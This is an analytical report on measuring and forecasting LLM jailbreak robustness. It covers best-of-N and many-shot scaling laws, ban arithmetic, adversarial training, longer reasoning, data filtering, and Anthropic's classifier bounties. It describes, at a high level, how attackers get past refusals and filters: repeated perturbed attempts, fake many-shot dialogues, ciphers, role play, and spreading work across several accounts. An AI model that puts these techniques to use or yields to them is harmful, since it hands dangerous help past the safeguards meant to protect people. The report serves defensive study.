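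Suppose a classifier independently blocks 99% of harmful replies, whatever the request. In the derivation, every p then falls to a hundredth of its old value, but the exponent b is unchanged. The attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to get the same result. If a classifier instead always recognised and blocked certain requests, however the attacker disguised them, p would be zero for those requests and no number of attempts would succeed.

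The Circuit Breakers defence may slightly change how attack success grows with attempts, and it seems to change which requests are hard to jailbreak. In a LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one commenter noted that the defence changed the exponent a bit compared with plain Llama 3, though the comparison is shaky because plain Llama 3 didn't follow a power law. The order in which requests were jailbroken on the Circuit Breakers model also matched the order on other models less well, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

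### What a fitted curve leaves open

If b = 0.5 and the constant is chosen so that the share of requests still refused after N attempts is N^(−0.5), that share is 10% after 100 attempts and 1% after 10,000. If 5% of the requests can never succeed and the other 95% behave as before, the share becomes 5% + 95% × N^(−0.5), which is 14.5% after 100 attempts and about 6% after 10,000. More attempts will bring it closer to 5% but never below.

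An analyst who had made only 100 attempts per request would not know which of these situations applied. The last column of the table shows what happens if the analyst fits a power law to the results at 10 and 100 attempts when 5% of the requests are in fact impossible.

| Attempts per request | Still refused, every request breakable | Still refused, 5% impossible | Power law fitted to the 5% case |
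|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Between 10 and 100 attempts, where there are data, the fitted curve stays within about half a percentage point of the true one, or about one request in 159. At 1,000 attempts the gap is about three requests, which could easily come from the choice of requests. With still more attempts, the fitted curve continues toward zero while the true one levels off at 5%.

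The formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted forces ASR towards 100% as the number of attempts, N, grows, whatever the data are, because aN^(−b) shrinks to zero for any positive b. They write that the trend "indicate[s] that BoN may eventually jailbreak any target request" and that confirming this needs work at much larger N. Their forecasts from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 were good, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text, but they did not test the curve beyond 10,000 attempts.

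Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty about whether a request can ever succeed, but doesn't remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an experiment can't measure success chances smaller than one divided by the number of samples. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt will fail in all of 10,000 attempts 99% of the time, so it will usually look the same as one that can never succeed. Knowing how the system works could remove the uncertainty, for example if a filter provably blocked every version of a request. For most practical purposes, though, a request that takes a billion attempts to succeed is as safe as one that never will.

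Power-law forecasts can also underestimate attack success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no clean power law and that the exponent rises with the number of attempts, N, so the remaining refusals fall faster than a fixed exponent predicts. In Biroli's model, request difficulty follows a distribution with fewer extremely hard cases than a power law requires. He fitted it to five open models using up to 100 attempts and found that it predicted attack success at 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed hints of this in GPT-4o's curve, which bent slightly downwards, and in their forecasts, which were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

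*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), as Biroli summarises it, reports a switch from a power law to exponential growth at large N. Biroli thinks the switch comes from the finite list of requests. This is plausible, because any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the average must follow that request's exponential. His own evidence is limited, however, because the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and most of the experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outsider can't do. Experiments that changed characters in the input supported the same structure.

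### Forecasting from small samples

A developer can't run 10,000 attempts on every request before each release, so it would be useful to estimate the result from a smaller test. Feng and colleagues tested the obvious method, which is to make 100 attempts on each request and use the observed success rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average, and all the large errors were underestimates. This method assumes that a request refused all 100 times will always be refused.

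Their alternative, SABER, fits a beta distribution to the success chances across all requests. This is a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 that behaves like a power of p near zero, so the derivation above applies. The method then carries the measured result forward:

share refused at N = share refused at n × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts in the test, and α, estimated by the fit, plays the role of b. If 10% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts and α = 0.5, the forecast share still refused after 10,000 is 10% × (100/10,000)^0.5, or 1%. Feng and colleagues tried the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the actual figure was 92.6%, compared with 89.4% predicted by this method and 77.2% by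 the obvious one.

A test with one attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text changes when each had one attempt per request. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The same could happen when comparing defences, so a developer that picks the defence with the better single-attempt score may get the one that is worse against a persistent attacker.

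SABER is impressively accurate, but it has the same limitation as the fitted power law. Its beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast always tends to 100% as attempts increase. The forecast also includes the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 500 as a success, then a request that the model refuses 1,000 times in a row has an 86% chance of being counted as broken. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand for this reason. Feng and colleagues used two automated judges and treated the judge as part of the random process being forecast. On Llama-3.1-8B, the random text attack's success rate was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other, a gap of almost ten points that is several times larger than the forecasting error.

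Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the risk that a model answering billions of queries receives one far more effective at eliciting harmful content than any in the developer's test set. For each test query, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply contains the harmful content. These estimates are useful even for queries that failed in the test, since a failed query's probability could be one in 100 or one in a billion.

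The forecast uses the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers can therefore use a sample of 1,000 queries to estimate the highest probability among 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the success probability of the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted the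 whole distribution did so in 72%. The rate of underestimates matters more for safety than the average error, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence or key word, which is quicker to compute than the usefulness of a full answer. The forecasts also apply only to queries from the same source as the test set, and Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt. Forecasts of this kind don't cover attack methods invented after a model's release.

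### Filling the prompt with examples

An attacker can also make a single message more effective by adding examples to it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), filled the prompt with a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then added the question they wanted answered. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceptive content. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Similar attacks worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

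The attacker's examples don't need to be on the same topic as the final question. When that question was about deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. This makes defense harder, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use examples of other things. The basic attack needs access through a developer's programming interface, since the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert a fake chat history.

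Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to particular harmful replies, and found that with n examples it followed

−(average log probability) = C n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is to begin with, α sets how quickly examples reduce the resistance, and K is the level below which resistance can't fall. If K is zero, enough examples make the harmful reply almost certain, but if K is 2.3, the typical probability never gets above 10%, however long the prompt is. The formula for best-of-N doesn't allow for such a limit.

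When K = 0, the formula is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, with C as its intercept and α as its slope. Ordinary refusal training raised the intercept but did not change the slope. Training aimed specifically at the attack, in which the model practised giving harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, had the same effect. The researchers also saw no significant change in K. Both kinds of training made the model harder to jailbreak with a short prompt, but each additional example still helped the attacker.

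The length of this delay depends on the slope. If K is zero, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples when α is 0.5 and 32 times as many when α is 0.2. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a fixed limit on prompt length. But developers keep raising that limit, which grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more on some models by April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Combining the attack with other jailbreaks can also lower the intercept again.

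The slope probably resists training because learning from examples in the prompt is a general ability of language models. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, and larger models, which learn faster from examples, were often easier to jailbreak this way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, argue that a model starts with a prior belief and updates it as it sees examples, roughly as a statistician would. On this view, refusal training lowers the model's initial estimate that it should comply, but enough examples can still raise that estimate. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power-law pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern isn't limited to models from 2023.

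In one test, changing the prompt before the model reads it worked much better than training. Against a prompt with 205 examples on deception, putting warning text before and after the user's input cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The test covered only one category of request, and Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful. Anthropic said it was still watching for versions of the attack that might evade detection.

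A low success rate for one attack can be misleading, because an attack that a developer has nearly stopped may still greatly reduce the number of attempts another attack needs. Hughes and colleagues later built a prompt with 100 examples that, on its own, succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined it with random changes and repeated attempts, they needed 274 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate, compared with about 6,000 without the examples.

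### When attempts run out

Best-of-N curves describe an attacker who can keep trying. Running 10,000 attempts on all 159 requests could take nearly 1.6 million messages, almost all of them attempts to get forbidden help and many visibly scrambled. Account-level monitoring exists to catch this kind of behaviour, and a ban ends the sequence of attempts. A rate limit alone only slows the attacker down, since 10,000 attempts at 100 a day take 100 days.

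Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of success before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With d = 5%, an account lasts about 20 failed attempts on average. A request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts then has only a 2% chance of succeeding before the account is banned, as in the earlier example of a suspension after 20 attempts, but one that succeeds once in ten attempts still has a 69% chance. Bans therefore help most against requests that were already hard to break, and they can't replace the refusal training or classifiers that make p small.

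With fifty accounts that the developer doesn't link to each other, an attacker's chance of success on the harder request would rise to 63%. So the price of an account that the developer will trust matters more than the number of attempts, and identity checks can raise that price. Attackers can also share the prompts they find. A prompt that works 15% of the time has a 96% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, so the next person to use it may succeed without being banned.

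None of this protects a model whose parameters anyone can download, because there is no account to close. A cap on attempts also does little against a many-shot attack, which may need only one message. The useful limits against that attack are on prompt length and on what a filter lets through to the model.

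## Experiments on what makes models harder to attack

Attackers can raise their success rate with more attempts and longer prompts. Developers can spend money on several defenses, which differ greatly in how much protection they give for the money: building more capable models, training them on attacks, letting them reason for longer before answering, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

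### General capability

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen no evidence that smarter models are the main source of progress against jailbreaks. He writes that people who worked on jailbreaks once thought the problem might fade as models got smarter, because a smart enough model would see what the user was trying to do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks that people devised in a public competition, and finds almost no relationship (R² = 0.097).

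R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line's predictions) ÷ (squared errors from guessing the average every time)

An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than guessing the average. At 0.097, GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation coefficient is the square root of R², about 0.31, and Davies confirms that the trend is slightly positive. Predicting robustness from GPQA scores would produce errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.097) is 0.95.

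Capability could still affect robustness even if R² is low. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.66. An effect would also be hard to detect if the models were all similarly capable. The comparison doesn't hold safeguards constant, so a capable model with careless safety training could hide a real benefit of capability. Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

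The finding rules out relying on capability alone. AISI thinks safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it, and the fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models came after several companies had added new layers of defence. Capability can even help the attacker. Cipher attacks exploit the fact that a strong model may understand a code or language that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

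### The gap between attacker and target

A larger experiment seems to contradict AISI's result. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. A target's capability predicted its robustness well, with an R² of 0.83 after the researchers left out four outliers. The attacking models imitated human methods such as role play and emotional appeals, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Safety-trained models usually refuse to help with jailbreaking, so the researchers first removed the refusals from 22 open models by retraining them on about 1,500 harmful examples.

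Success depended on the gap between the two models. It fell gradually as the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, approached the attacker's, and quickly once the target was ahead. The researchers measured the gap on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Their median fit across targets was

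logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker exactly as capable as its target would succeed on 31% of requests. To forecast how often human attackers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues treated a person as a model that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. By their formula, this person would succeed on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, on 11% against one that scores 95%, and on 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

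The two results are compatible if capability mainly protects a model against attackers weaker than itself. AISI's attackers were people, while Panfilov and colleagues used models as attackers. The best of these scored about 62%, and every closed frontier model it attacked scored higher. Their targets also ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's o3, which makes a trend easier to detect.

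Relying heavily on the forecast for human attackers would be a mistake. People can reuse a successful trick on other requests, which these automated attackers did not do, and they can get help from unlocked open models, which improve every year. Another reason for caution is the four outliers, early Llama models that resisted far better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers attributed this to heavy safety training, yet Andriushchenko and colleagues had already broken Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B on every request they tried, using attacks fitted to each model. The curve describes attacks by persuasion, and it may not hold for attackers who search for weaknesses by other means.

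### Model size and training on attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether attackers or defenders gain more as both use more computing power. They worked mainly with language models retrained as classifiers, for instance to decide whether an email is spam. Even tiny models do most of these tasks well, so the researchers could compare models from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. Using classifiers also meant that nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The results apply more directly to safeguard classifiers than to chatbots.

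Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, a suffix attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that, across three sizes of Qwen 2.5 chat model, the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack.

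Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

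To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on a line with slope s:

attack compute needed ∝ (training compute)^s

The slope s was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer who did 100 times as much adversarial training would make attacks take only ten times as much compute.

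This is less discouraging than it looks, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to spend compute on each new input. A universal jailbreak would remove that advantage. Larger models also started from a better position, since attacking them took more compute for the same amount spent on defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolation assumes that developers train on the attacks they will face. Large models kept most of their protection when the researchers moved the adversarial text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably did so when the text was moved to the beginning.

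### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the robustness of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model on the attacks.

Longer reasoning helped most when the right behaviour was clear. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. The success rate of a many-shot attack of any fixed length fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings. On nearly every task, longer reasoning reduced the success even of attackers with white-box access, who could directly set the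 numbers that represent the input. With enough of these artificial inputs, however, they still succeeded almost every time.

Longer reasoning gave mixed results on requests for harmful help. It steadily improved resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but an automated attacker that could rephrase each request and learn from its failures succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The attacker typically began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a question that many people could ask for good reasons. Zaremba and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader and the company's policies, which allowed many of the answers that the grader marked as harmful. They may be right, but the result still shows a limit of longer reasoning, which can help a model apply a rule but can't close a loophole in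 it.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

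The longest reasoning doubled the testers' work, which is useful but a much weaker result than on arithmetic, where attacks almost never succeeded. The middle levels of reasoning hardly differed, and with 20 successes at each level, some of the variation is probably chance.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

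Later work found that longer reasoning helps only under some conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that it made smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read the reasoning, making it longer consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training. It suggests that a model can reason its way to the right rule more easily when an attacked input resembles its training data. Longer reasoning therefore supplements other defences, and a developer who skips adversarial training may gain little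 from it.

### The long record of image classifiers

The longest series of measurements comes from image classifiers, whose early defences mostly failed under adaptive attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker has white-box access and may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

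The better of the defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' tests in 2018 scored 47%. An older copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website lists a 2019 method at 59.53%. The record stood at 71.07% in 2023, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That was still the top entry in April 2026, though this may be partly because researchers moved on to language models. On a harder version with 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench was 42.66%.

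One entry shows why these figures need continual checking. MeanSparse added a processing step to Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier and scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. A stronger attack, using the kind of smooth approximation Athalye and colleagues had introduced, cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the original classifier's score.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. This loss resembles over-refusal in chatbots.

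Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing would solve the problem. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted their average error, or loss, with

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became, a floor that the best-of-N formula does not include. The fit implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best classifier had needed a little over 10^21. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and it applies only to the training methods they studied, but it suggests that using more computation on those methods is a hopeless way to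 reach human performance.

The 90% ceiling was partly due to a flaw in the test. The researchers took the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier and asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label them. By their criteria, 727 were invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Assuming that people would correctly label every picture the classifier got right, average human accuracy was about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small, and all three human judges came from the same team, but the problem resembles the one with OpenAI's ambiguous requests. In both cases, some apparent failures of robustness were inputs that no longer had a clear right answer.

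Even 79% is poor for a ten-class problem after more than a decade of research. This is strong evidence that adversarial training will not produce absolute robustness. It is weaker evidence about chatbots that people can only reach through an account, because someone attacking an image model in these experiments can see the whole model and never gets banned.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

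Refusal training, adversarial training and longer reasoning all leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to stop people from getting it out. Anyone who downloads an open model can easily undo refusal training, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their 1,500 examples. A developer can instead remove documents on a subject such as dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model never learns it. A jailbreak may still get this model to answer, but the answer should be useless. Tests of filtering therefore have to measure the model's knowledge of the subject as well as its refusals.

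In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training. An attacker has to find suitable documents and teach a filtered model the subject, rather than just getting it to stop refusing.

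Filtering protects much less when the attacker supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous material given to them, for example by a search tool. Filtering should therefore work best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and least well against someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them. A developer who connects a filtered model to the internet would still need classifiers to check what it retrieves and writes.

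Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer may be able to separate documents about enhancing viruses from the rest of biology, but ransomware relies on ordinary programming skills that customers want. A very capable model might infer some of the removed information from the general science left in its training data. AISI calls the evidence for filtering early and says it is unclear how precisely developers can target harmful knowledge in practice.

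## Public challenges and bounties against classifier defences

Most models still contain the dangerous knowledge that data filtering would remove, so developers also rely on safeguard classifiers. Anthropic has tested its screening system, Constitutional Classifiers, largely by paying outsiders to break it, and has published results for several versions, including the failures. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, worked with AISI on a similar test of AI agents from many developers.

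### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic calls its written list of permitted and forbidden content a "constitution". Perez and Sharma, whose team at Anthropic built the system, found the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

The team turns the list into training data. A model trained to be helpful and never refuse writes questions in every category and answers them. Language models then translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. The team also adds a large pool of harmless questions. When a new danger or kind of attack appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

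The original system has two classifiers. One reads the user's message. The other reads the reply while the model is writing it and estimates, after each token, how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops there. Since one high score is enough to end a reply, the training uses the highest score so far:

estimate after token t = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

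Here s₁ is the classifier's score after the first token, s₂ its score after the second, and so on. Training on the maximum penalises even a brief false alarm in a harmless reply. It can also be unstable because each example adjusts only the highest score, so the researchers start with the raw scores and gradually switch to the maximum.

### The prototype bounty

The first test was an invitation-only bounty on a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bounties for security flaws, and 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find one method that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

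None of the 113 methods participants submitted got answers to all ten questions, though nine got more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no single method got more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six by combining methods. One method had seemed to work on every question because a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered, and a real attacker could have used the same bug.

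The figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. The average estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team calibrated this estimate with participants' own reports, which may be too high.

Many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got very long replies that scored points because they included so much material. The team also reran a sample of the participants' prompts against different layers of defence. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no protection, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

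The prototype filter frustrated skilled attackers for the two months of the bounty, but it did so by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That refusal rate is too high for any company to sell the chatbot.

### The automated test of a cheaper version

The team then trained smaller classifiers with a much longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, covering only chemical weapons. They tested this version by generating 10,000 jailbreak prompts and running them on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers, but nobody attacked it by hand. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and compute costs rose by 23.7%.

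Over-refusal was low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons from the bounty, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Even the chemical-weapons version affected people asking about chemistry more noticeably than other users.

Cutting the attacks' success rate by a factor of twenty is a large improvement. The test's most important limitation is that the attacks were written in advance, so no attacker could see an attempt fail and try something else. The team also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak dataset, which may have inflated the result. It did include techniques kept out of the training data, which makes the test fairer.

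### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic opened a third test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Perez and Sharma, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The team judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer in the prompt and rework the method for some other questions. The other two got all eight answers with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The most successful strategies in the demo included familiar techniques such as ciphers, role play and swapping dangerous words for harmless ones.

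The demo was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The team also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against accounts that kept triggering them. Still, the public succeeded in less than a week, whereas 183 invited testers had failed to do the same in two months against the stricter prototype.

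### Later versions and later bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the defence, each of which faced a bounty with eight target questions. The paper classes a jailbreak method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute added (oldest version = 100) |
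|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours each to find, according to the people who found them. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The zero for the version with two classifiers in sequence means that no method got all eight answers in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, which is harder than getting half the detail.

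The newest version begins with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed and turns it into a probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation. The system sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores.

The savings are the clearest improvement, because the evidence for better robustness rests on only a few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 of these on average, and a version that was no better would still have had about a 12% chance of producing one or none. At the rate of the version with two classifiers in sequence, that chance would have been about 48%, so the bounties can't show which of the two newest versions is more robust.

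Anthropic has continued to offer bounties. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to a programme for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The current programme pays up to $35,000, according to Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's permission to publish the test questions or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. These restrictions prevent working attacks from spreading, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of the results.

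The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, also cover cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of the newest version in the table, because the Fable 5 safeguards cover more subjects and hand the request to an older model instead of refusing it.

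### How much zero findings can prove

A bounty that finds nothing does not show that there is nothing to find, but it does put a limit on how easy finding a jailbreak can be. Suppose that participants discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

The higher the discovery rate λ, the less likely a run of T hours without a discovery. The usual 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T. For the 3,000 hours of the prototype bounty, the bound is 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The table uses the same method for the other tests, with the standard adjustment for the one discovery in the demo.

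| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, newest version | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

Somebody succeeded in the demo and nobody did in the two later tests, but the demo gives a tighter bound on the success rate because people spent more time on it. The difference between one success and none could also be due to chance. If the demo's observed rate of one success per 3,700 hours had applied to the prototype, there would still have been a 44% chance of no successes in 3,000 hours.

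These bounds hold only if the rate is constant and future attackers resemble the participants. Both conditions are doubtful.

The rate of successful jailbreaks probably changes during a test, because attackers learn. In Anthropic's seven-day demo, all four people who passed every level did so in the last two days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Some of the delay was to be expected, because participants had to work through the levels and Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day. But the delay also means that results from the first thousand hours of a test are of little use for predicting results from the next thousand.

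How the hours are divided among participants also matters. The prototype bounty's 3,000 hours average about 16 per active participant, while the universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took one person 100 hours to find. If a jailbreak needs 100 hours of one person's accumulated experience, no number of people who each give up after 16 will find it. Some participants surely worked much longer than the average, but the total alone doesn't show how many.

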